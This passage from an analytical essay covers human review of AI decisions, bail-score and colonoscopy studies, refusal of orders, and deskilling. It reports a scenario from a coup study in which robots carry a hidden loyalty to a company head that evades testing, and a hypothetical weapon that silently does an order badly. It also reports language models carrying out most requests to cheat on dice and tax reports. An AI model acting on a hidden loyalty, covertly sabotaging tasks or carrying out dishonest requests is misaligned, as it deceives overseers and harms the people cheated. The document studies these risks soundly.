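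Nobody can observe what defendants given bail would have done if the judge had released them on a promise instead, but the random split still allows a comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the score. Each group should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a promise. If fewer of those released in one group go on to offend, the judge must have set bail for more of the likely offenders in that group. The judge released 705 people on a promise in each group. Of these, 211 committed new offences in the group without the score and 202 in the group with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison for all three outcomes and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

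Letting the score decide would not have been better either. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for the judge, and more of the people it chose for this would have behaved well after release. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge when given the same facts as the score. Newer models might do better, but the judge also had information neither program received, including a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes details from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

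In a second trial, by contrast, the judges were harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 53 per cent of all cases without a printout, the judge set bail although the score would have recommended release. With a printout, this fell to 46 per cent, and the share of people released without bail rose from 18 to 24 per cent. Whether that was an improvement depends on one's values. In general, the worse one thinks it is to impose bail, the better the decisions made with the score look.

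*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. By any reasonable test, the judges in both trials really did decide. Unlike an insurer's doctor with a batch of rejections, a judge has her own sources of information and considerable independence from the software's supplier. But the Wisconsin result shows that a machine's advice may not improve a decision even when a person fully controls it.

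### When a reviewer adds mistakes

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common expectation that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the person made the final choice in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements.

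On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, an AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73 per cent of the time and people did so 81 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Whether the AI explained its answers or reported how confident it was made no significant difference.

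A careful reviewer can introduce as many errors as she corrects. In an invented example, a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file and catches half of these errors, which is better than many of the radiologists managed. She also wrongly overturns only 1 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, but that adds about 10 new errors to the 10 she missed. The total is still about 20, and about half of the decisions she overturned had been correct.

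The result changes if the program is better or worse and the reviewer's habits stay the same.

| Program's errors in 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

She removes two in five of the worst program's errors, but with the best program she more than doubles the number of errors. This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found, and it implies that reviewing every case gets harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as programs improve. To reduce errors with the best program, she would have to overturn fewer than one in 400 of its correct decisions.

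The totals leave out how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the program refused 320 claims, all 20 of its errors were among them, and the office allowed the reviewer to reverse refusals but not payments. With the same habits, she would correct 10 of the wrongful refusals and wrongly overturn about 3 of the 300 correct ones. That would leave 13 errors instead of 20, with 10 people refused money they needed and 3 paid money they were not entitled to. The office would then have a good reason to keep her, especially if it thought a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment.

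### What would make review real

A reviewer first needs time. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, study programmers who approve code written by AI agents, but their argument applies to any queue. If a file takes ten minutes to understand, a reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the machine sends her 480, she has a minute for each and has to go by some quick signal, such as a green tick. She still has the authority to approve each decision but can no longer understand it, and neither can anyone else. The log records only that she approved, whether or not she understood. Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automatic checks makes this worse, because they give her more green ticks but no more time.

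One solution is to send her fewer cases. Suppose the benefits program can pick out the 100 claims with its lowest confidence scores, and these contain 12 of its 20 errors. If she reads only those, with the same habits as before, she corrects 6 errors and adds about 1. That leaves 15 errors instead of 20, and she reads only a tenth of the claims. She would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the program can give a wrong decision a high confidence score.

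The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine. Petrov's reasons for doubting the satellites came from elsewhere, and the Wisconsin judge had the police affidavit. Forming her own opinion before she sees the machine's may help the reviewer just as much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures using more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. In the usual one, the AI gives advice and a person decides. In the other, a person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer breaks the tie. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

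This gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, but the procedure also caught fewer of its errors, which should worry anyone who values review as a protection against the machine. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, those who had its advice accepted it 34 per cent of the time, while the tie-breaker reached the same answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people with its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, but the tie-breaker sided against the AI in 47 per cent of cases. People working alone tend to make the same mistakes as the machine. The procedure still got more answers right overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. An office that mainly fears wrongful refusals could use a simpler rule and pay the claim whenever either the person or the program would pay it.

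People do not always defer to machines, and in these experiments they mostly ignored good advice from them. The radiologists may have deferred more because they had just watched the program get ten answers right in a row.

Time and information don't help a reviewer if overruling the machine has no effect. In Baltimore County, safety staff correctly cancelled the alert about the bag of crisps within two minutes, but armed police still surrounded the students. Employers can also discourage disagreement. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length a program predicted. UnitedHealth said that the program was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Under a target like that, a reviewer could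 formally disagree but would have a strong reason not to. To make blame more even, an employer could ask staff for written reasons when they follow the machine in serious cases, as well as when they overrule it.

Finally, somebody has to check the reviewer. How often she overrules the machine is a poor measure of her work, because a perfect reviewer of the benefits program would overturn only 2 per cent of its decisions. Airport security uses a better method, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. A benefits office could similarly plant 50 decisions it knows to be wrong among a month's 5,000. If a reviewer approves 45 of them, her approval gives little assurance that the other decisions are right. The office could also have a second person recheck a sample of the decisions she overturned, to see how many the machine had got right.

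An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the AI Act require tests of human oversight. It gives examples of oversight that worked, including British child welfare staff who corrected a program's bad advice. But in an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the program worked. Experience alone therefore can't replace testing, and reviewers who rarely decide cases unaided may lose the skill they need to check the program.

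A reviewer who has all this could also take on the decision as her own, as Susienka asks of a judge or doctor. Where there are too many cases for that, Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making people responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system. An insurer that did this would no longer need a doctor to sign each rejection. Instead, it would name the manager who approved the program and keeps it running, and that manager would have to explain its error rate.

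## What changes when no person has to carry out the order

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes. But some wrong orders are not mistakes, because the government that gives them wants exactly what it asks for. A person who has to carry out such an order can refuse, and Padilha thinks a country gives this up when it buys police robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quotes him as saying that a policeman who finds an order problematic "can say no", but with a machine "there's nobody to say anything". His argument runs:

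1. Rulers need other people to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those people refuse orders they think are wrong, and rulers have to allow for this.
3. A machine built to obey never refuses.
4. So rulers who replace these people with obedient machines escape a check on their power.

Padilha told Daswani that automated violence is "the door to fascism". He thought Verhoeven's *RoboCop* had already made this connection, because Murphy has to fight the directives in his own head before he can disobey (Uproxx).

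### Why rulers need people to obey

Hannah Arendt (1969) defended the first premise in *Reflections on Violence*. She pointed out that governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, yet revolutions succeed, because weapons help a government only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, arms changed hands within hours. When student protests shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle could not simply command his generals' support, so he left Paris to ask for it and had to make concessions to get it.

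Arendt thought only robot soldiers could free rulers from needing people to obey them, by letting "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased. She also quoted a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a few years. That forecast was badly wrong, but her point about obedience does not depend on when robots replace soldiers.

### A general who refused and a battalion that did not

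On 17 May 1989, Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law on Beijing, where students were occupying Tiananmen Square. War on the Rocks reports that a senior member of the Central Military Commission passed the order to a group of commanders the next day. Within hours it reached Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, who refused to carry it out. A military court tried him in 1990 and sent him to prison. A six-hour video of the trial surfaced in 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives the transcript. Xu told the court that he had acted on his conscience and professional judgement, according to Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths*.

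The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him, and its soldiers were among those who killed civilians on the night of 3 June. Xu's case supports the second premise, since an officer did refuse and suffered greatly for it. It also shows that one refusal may achieve little when the government has two weeks to find someone else.

Even when people have to carry out an order, often nobody or almost nobody refuses. In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp was ordered to have his German police battalion shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in occupied Poland. Trapp was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of his roughly 500 men stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

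A sceptic could conclude that a check which fails so badly is no great loss. But rare refusals can still limit a ruler if he needs particular people and needs them quickly. Suppose a president who has lost an election can stay in office only if ten commanders all help him, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, all ten will help him only 35 per cent of the time. If he has time to replace anyone who refuses with a deputy who is just as likely to obey, his chance rises to 90 per cent. Refusal is therefore a better protection against a sudden seizure of power than against a massacre, which any willing men can carry out. (Real commanders also watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, or a show of force may silence them all.)

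Machines change this calculation even if they sometimes refuse. If one program controls all ten units, they all obey or all refuse together. A program with a 90 per cent chance of obeying therefore gives the president all ten units 90 per cent of the time, although it refuses as often as an average commander. But a program that reliably refused such orders would stop all ten units.

### Machines loyal to one person

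*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that autonomous weapons could make military coups easier. Stable democracies rarely have such coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with autonomous weapons would not need to persuade any soldiers or control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be less effective against a ruler who could replace the strikers with machines.

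In one of the report's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival threatens it. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which takes priority, so the robots obey some of his illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI company builds in a hidden loyalty to himself that the army's tests fail to detect, much as OmniCorp hid the protection of executives in its software.

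These scenarios are forecasts, since they assume an army equipped throughout with machines far more capable than those of 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that a ruler would have to trust such machines to seize power for him, with few people left to keep them in check. This might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but citizens would be no safer if he misjudged the machines.

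### Whether war becomes easier to start

Robots could also remove a check on leaders who do not want to seize power at home. Padilha has said that the Vietnam War ended because American soldiers were dying. In Reason's *RoboCop Reboot Tackles the Ethics of Mechanized War*, he adds that when soldiers no longer die, there is no political pressure at home to end wars. HuffPost's *Automated Wars Rob Us of Humanity* warns that automated wars could become so common that "war" would no longer seem the right word for them.

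If he is right, robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers in each war but more in total, because there would be more wars. Suppose soldiers kill 1,000 civilians per war and robots kill 600. Robots would kill more civilians overall if their owner fought more than five wars for every three it would have fought with soldiers. Nobody knows whether the increase would be that large, and other deterrents would remain, such as the cost of war and the enemy's ability to strike back.

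Reluctance to risk soldiers can also prevent wars that a country ought to fight. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia, and it did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda the following year. This argument also concerns the risk to soldiers, not who makes the decision. A remotely piloted drone removes the same risk, but its pilot can still refuse to fire.

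### Machines that refuse to break the law

One reply to Padilha is that engineers need not build machines that always obey. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in government and other high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, so it would break the law whenever it expected the benefit to him to outweigh the harm to him. They propose instead an agent that treats a legal duty as a reason in itself to comply, or at least behaves as if it did.

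O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. In the United States the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff would be innocent, since the agent had deceived them, and in some states he could not sue the government either. Fear of punishment would not restrain the agent, and suing afterwards would not help the prisoner, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the restraint built into the agent beforehand.

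Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, and future ones could consult a lawyer in hard cases. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal is new mainly because it gives machines legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law even when told not to, before trusting them with power.

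O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that machines follow the law would stop a president who ordered his robots to arrest the opposition, but not one who had changed the law first. Two days after Xu refused, China's premier signed a martial law order, and the constitution let his government impose martial law on parts of Beijing. A machine that followed Chinese law might have refused on 18 May and gone to Beijing on 20 May, though it might still have refused to fire on unarmed people. A machine that applied the Fugitive Slave Act perfectly would also have been following the law. The proposal therefore replaces only part of human refusal, because people sometimes refuse orders that are legal but wrong.

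They also consider a complete ban on government use of AI agents. They take no firm position but doubt it would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign governments might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise private companies' AI.

### Machines that refuse on their own judgement

An engineer could go further and let the machine refuse any order it judges to be wrong. AI models already decline some requests, such as help with committing a crime. But an army would have trouble trusting a weapon that did this. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a machine classifies both lawful and unlawful orders correctly 99 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and probably the unlawful one as well. Almost every refusal would be a mistake, and some might come during an attack. Commanders would soon demand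 a way to override refusals, and a commander planning a coup could use that override too.

People make such mistakes too, but an officer who refuses can explain himself, as Xu did at his trial, and others can decide whether he was right. A machine might instead accept the order and do the job badly without saying so. If a weapon did this, its commander would not know that it had objected, and so could neither correct it nor reconsider the order.

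Replacing soldiers with machines would also change who decides which orders to refuse. Among soldiers, that decision is spread across thousands of people with different upbringings and loyalties. If a company trains the program that controls every weapon, its engineers decide in advance which orders an entire army will refuse.

Forethought considers several ways for a machine to settle cases where its rules are unclear, and finds a danger in each. If the machine followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, those people would have too much power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee would be able to stage a coup. If it interpreted the rules itself, it might act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

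Its suggestions that do not depend on a machine's moral judgement are more promising. One is to bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home, which is close to what the film's Dreyfus Act requires and has the same weakness of protecting nobody in Tehran. Another is to require orders from several people for large groups of weapons. A third is for armies to buy from several suppliers, which would make it less likely that one hidden loyalty or faulty rule controlled all the weapons. Requiring several people's approval comes closest to restoring what Padilha fears losing, because a ruler would again need the cooperation of people who could refuse, but it works only while those people are free to do so.

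### Cheating through a machine

Handing an order to a machine may also change the person who gives it. Trapp had to tell his men face to face what he wanted them to do, but an official who sets a target for a program need not describe the result to anyone, even himself. Psychologists call this separation between a person and the harm he causes *moral distance*.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a dice game. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

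In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program do it. One of these three wrote rules for what the program should report for each possible roll. Another chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Among those who delegated, the results were almost the same as in the first study.

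| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | about 50% |
| Set the program's goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Anyone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows they are asking for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can do so without specifying how the program should pursue it.

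The last figure may exaggerate the dishonesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as lying. Such dials would still be worrying, because the victim loses the money whether or not anyone meant to lie. The gap between people who reported for themselves and those who wrote rules is harder to explain this way, and the researchers had not expected it.

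### How people and machines responded to dishonest requests

In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked people and machines to cheat about equally often. The researchers recruited the human agents separately and paid them more for following instructions. When asked to cheat fully, the human agents still often reported the rolls honestly, whereas the language models nearly always cheated.

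In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers, and an agent then declared their income for tax, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. This time participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, intending them to declare 83 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while the four models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

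The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the dice game. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the participant's own instructions, forbade the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. To use this method widely, a developer would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and forbid it separately. Newer models have since replaced the four tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so the exact rates are a poor guide to machines in late 2026.

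Many of the human agents gave up money to avoid a small lie, which supports Padilha's second premise. But they were strangers online with nothing to fear from refusing, whereas soldiers have officers to obey and comrades to face, as Trapp's men did. The stakes were also cents rather than lives, so the experiment is much better evidence about expense claims and tax returns than about shootings.

Delegating to a machine does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when programs acted for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, perhaps because choosing a policy in advance made them think about the whole group. The paper also cites an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick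 the one who would give away the least, so moral distance did not begin with machines.

How people delegate seems to matter a great deal. A benefits manager who would never write "refuse the man who was sitting with his dying neighbour" might well set a program to cut spending by 5 per cent. The program might then refuse him, with no clerk to object. If the refusals became a scandal, the blame might fall on whoever was nearest and not on the manager. An office could make this harder by showing the manager fifty real claims that the new setting would refuse, and asking her to approve the refusals before it took effect.

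Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do, and always giving people the option not to delegate. Many people might take that option. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants in the dice and tax games, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves next time.

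## Whether people lose the ability to judge

The option of doing a task oneself is of little use to someone who no longer knows how. A benefits official whose software has decided every claim for five years might take back a difficult case and find that she can't remember what to look for.

*Deskilling* means losing an ability because a machine now does the task that kept it in practice. People also use the word for three related losses. An official who has lost the skill of judging claims can't tell a good excuse from a bad one even when she tries. She may instead have kept the skill but stopped using it, and approve claims without really reading them. She may see that the program is wrong but no longer have the authority to overrule it. Or her office may have lost the shared practice that teaches newcomers, because nobody discusses hard claims with trainees any more. A manager could restore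 her authority in an afternoon, but retraining her would take months, and if everyone who knew the work has retired, there may be nobody left to train her.

In February 2026, Brazil's medical council approved a rule that leaves the final decision with the doctor. Hospitals may not punish doctors who reject an algorithm's advice, or set targets that override their clinical judgement. But GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026) points out that the rule gives doctors only the right to disagree with the machine and can't give them the competence to do so.

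### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to erode the skills that operators still need. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means taking over when something goes wrong. Emergencies call for more skill than usual, but an operator who has spent months watching screens is out of practice. She may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from her own adjustments.

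Suppose operators at a chemical plant used to adjust the process by hand 200 times a year, and a new system handles 198 of these adjustments. The operators still make the two hardest ones, but with 198 fewer chances a year to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

She thought classroom teaching would not fill the gap, because people forget what they rarely use and understand little of what they have never tried. The plants of 1983 still worked well partly because their operators had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have done.

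Even a fully skilled operator may lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Before automation, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds has no time for that.

Her argument applies to offices too. If a benefits office sends its reviewer only the claims its program rates with the least confidence, the reviewer saves a great deal of time. But she no longer sees the ordinary claims from which she learned to recognize unusual ones.

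When the autopilot disconnected on the Air France flight that crashed in 2009, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to do this. The autopilot normally flew that part of the journey, so the pilots may never have learned the skill, rather than forgotten it. One accident can't show that autopilots make pilots worse in general, but airlines do take the risk seriously. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, mentions that pilots now get special training to maintain their skills.

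### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

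The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the program was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. The doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors might miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took.

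Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that such programs raise detection, so something else may have lowered the rate. Or the doctors may have become worse, and the program made up only part of the loss. In that case, the trials may have overstated its benefits. In a trial that covered only the second period, the program would appear to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent.

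Chance may also have played a part. One centre's rate started at 39.7 per cent and fell by 12 percentage points, and unusually good months are often followed by ordinary ones. Without that centre, the study's figures give a fall from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, which chance could more easily explain.

If the program caused the decline, it probably affected the doctors' habits more than their skill. They still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the program become less focused when it is off. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The team also did not test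 whether the decline was reversible.

### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

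| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after the program arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. People might therefore regain a lost habit of searching when they have to rely on themselves again.

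The trial has weaknesses too. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations nearly two years after they started, on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that final phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they paid it little attention, in which case it couldn't have weakened their skills much. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the program was introduced, but ordinary learning could explain that too.

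*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", its term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That seems right. The evidence so far gives some reason to expect people to search less carefully while they are used to a machine's help, but little reason to think experienced doctors permanently lose their skill within months.

These studies provide even less evidence about newcomers, because every doctor in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to do colonoscopies before the program arrived. GZH's column asks what will happen to a doctor who trains entirely with AI on the day it breaks down or makes a confident mistake.

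In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with help from a language model. Centrum.cz describes the study in *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*. Its other article reports that those who let AI write the code and simply accepted it scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without AI. Those who asked it questions and wanted explanations did better, but they chose how to use it, so part of that difference may be that curious people learn more anyway. The experiment didn't test whether people lose skills they already have, but an employer who looked only at the finished code might not notice that a new programmer had learned less.

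Access to a model does not make a person reason better either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on average, doctors who could not scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. The trial did not measure deskilling, but it shows that a hospital can't infer from a model's score how well its doctors will do with the model. The review recommends testing doctors with and without the AI.

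### Whether moral judgement can decay

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that moral skill is also at risk. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, draws on Aristotle, who held that people become honest or brave by repeatedly doing honest or brave things, at first with guidance from someone who already does them well. Applied to war, her argument runs:

1. People learn to judge when force is right by making such decisions and learning from the results.
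2. Autonomous weapons take over the decisions that would give soldiers this practice.
3. So soldiers who rely on them will lose this skill or never acquire it.
4. An army needs the skill, and it is also valuable in itself.
5. So there is a moral cost in handing these decisions to machines, even if the machines decide better.

Keeping a supervisor on the loop would not solve the problem. Someone who watches dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second to veto each shot gets hardly any practice at judging. Vallor also asks how such a person could become qualified to overrule the machine, since experts who can overrule a decision have normally made many like it and heard from others when they were wrong.

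The first premise needs a qualification, because practice improves moral judgement only if someone corrects the mistakes. Trapp's police battalion took part in many more killings after Józefów, and for most of its men killing became easier. Vallor's argument therefore applies best to armies with good officers and honest reviews of what went wrong.

Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it, and that this is an empirical question. Researchers could test for moral deskilling by randomly assigning new benefits officials either to decide claims themselves or to approve a program's decisions. After a year, both groups would decide the same fifty claims without help. Some claims would contain an unusual fact, like the dying neighbour. Because some answers couldn't be marked right or wrong, the researchers could count how many officials noticed the fact,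 and have readers assess each official's reasons without knowing which group the official was in. They could also warn half of each group that some claims were unusual. If the approvers did worse than the deciders without the warning but equally well with it, they would have lost the habit of looking for unusual facts but kept the skill of judging them.

The dice game could provide a second test. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when a program reported for them, but this shows only how people behave while they delegate. A longer experiment could have participants delegate for several weeks and then report their own rolls. If fewer of them were honest than in a group that had never delegated, delegation would have changed the participants themselves. There seems to be no published experiment of either kind, so moral deskilling remains a plausible hypothesis.

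Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. An army whose officers have good moral judgement might still be unable to stop an unlawful strike if its procedures give them no chance to object.

### Skills that people can do without

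*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing their skills through relying too much on AI. But people have given up many skills without harm. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that many doctors would now struggle to examine a heart and lungs the way doctors did in the eighteenth century, without a stethoscope.

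The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replied that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train a program at one point in time, and it may get worse as the world changes. A doctor can tell that her stethoscope is broken without knowing the older method, but she may need to be good at finding adenomas to notice that a program has begun to miss them. People need to preserve a skill only if they use it to check the machine, need it when the machine fails, or value it for its own sake. Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as many people think craftsmanship is.

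Handing over one task may also improve how people do others. In a study that Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot said they planned less in abnormal flying conditions, which the autopilot was handling, but more in emergencies on board, probably because they did not have to fly the aircraft at the same time. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, also allows that technology could strengthen moral skills as well as weaken them, but doubts that market and cultural forces now favour the better outcome.

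Training can preserve some of what matters. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. (Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so she thought training should teach general strategies.)

A benefits office could do something similar without adding many mistakes. Suppose its program gets 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong and its officials get 50 wrong. If officials decided one claim in ten before seeing the program's answer, they would make about five mistakes in every 100 of those claims, compared with two for the program. Comparing the answers afterwards would catch some of these mistakes and give the officials the feedback that practice requires. One claim in ten may not be enough practice, however, because the doctors in the Polish study still did nearly half their examinations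 without AI.

Practice does much more harm in war. If a machine would wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, letting soldiers decide so that they keep their skill means that more civilians die. Vallor doubts that simulators can replace real combat, because they lack its moral gravity. She suggests using autonomous weapons only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and otherwise using AI to give soldiers better information and feedback. Her suggestion leaves open what to do where the machine is better but soldiers' judgement is not gravely inadequate.

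### Institutions that no longer need people

Even people who keep their judgement may find that it stops making a difference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies without a coup, a rebellion by machines or any sudden leap in technology:

1. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
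2. As machines replace people, this dependence weakens.
3. Voting and spending then lose force too, because people have less money and companies that profit from the change can use theirs to influence politics.
4. So institutions may drift away from what people want until people can no longer correct them.

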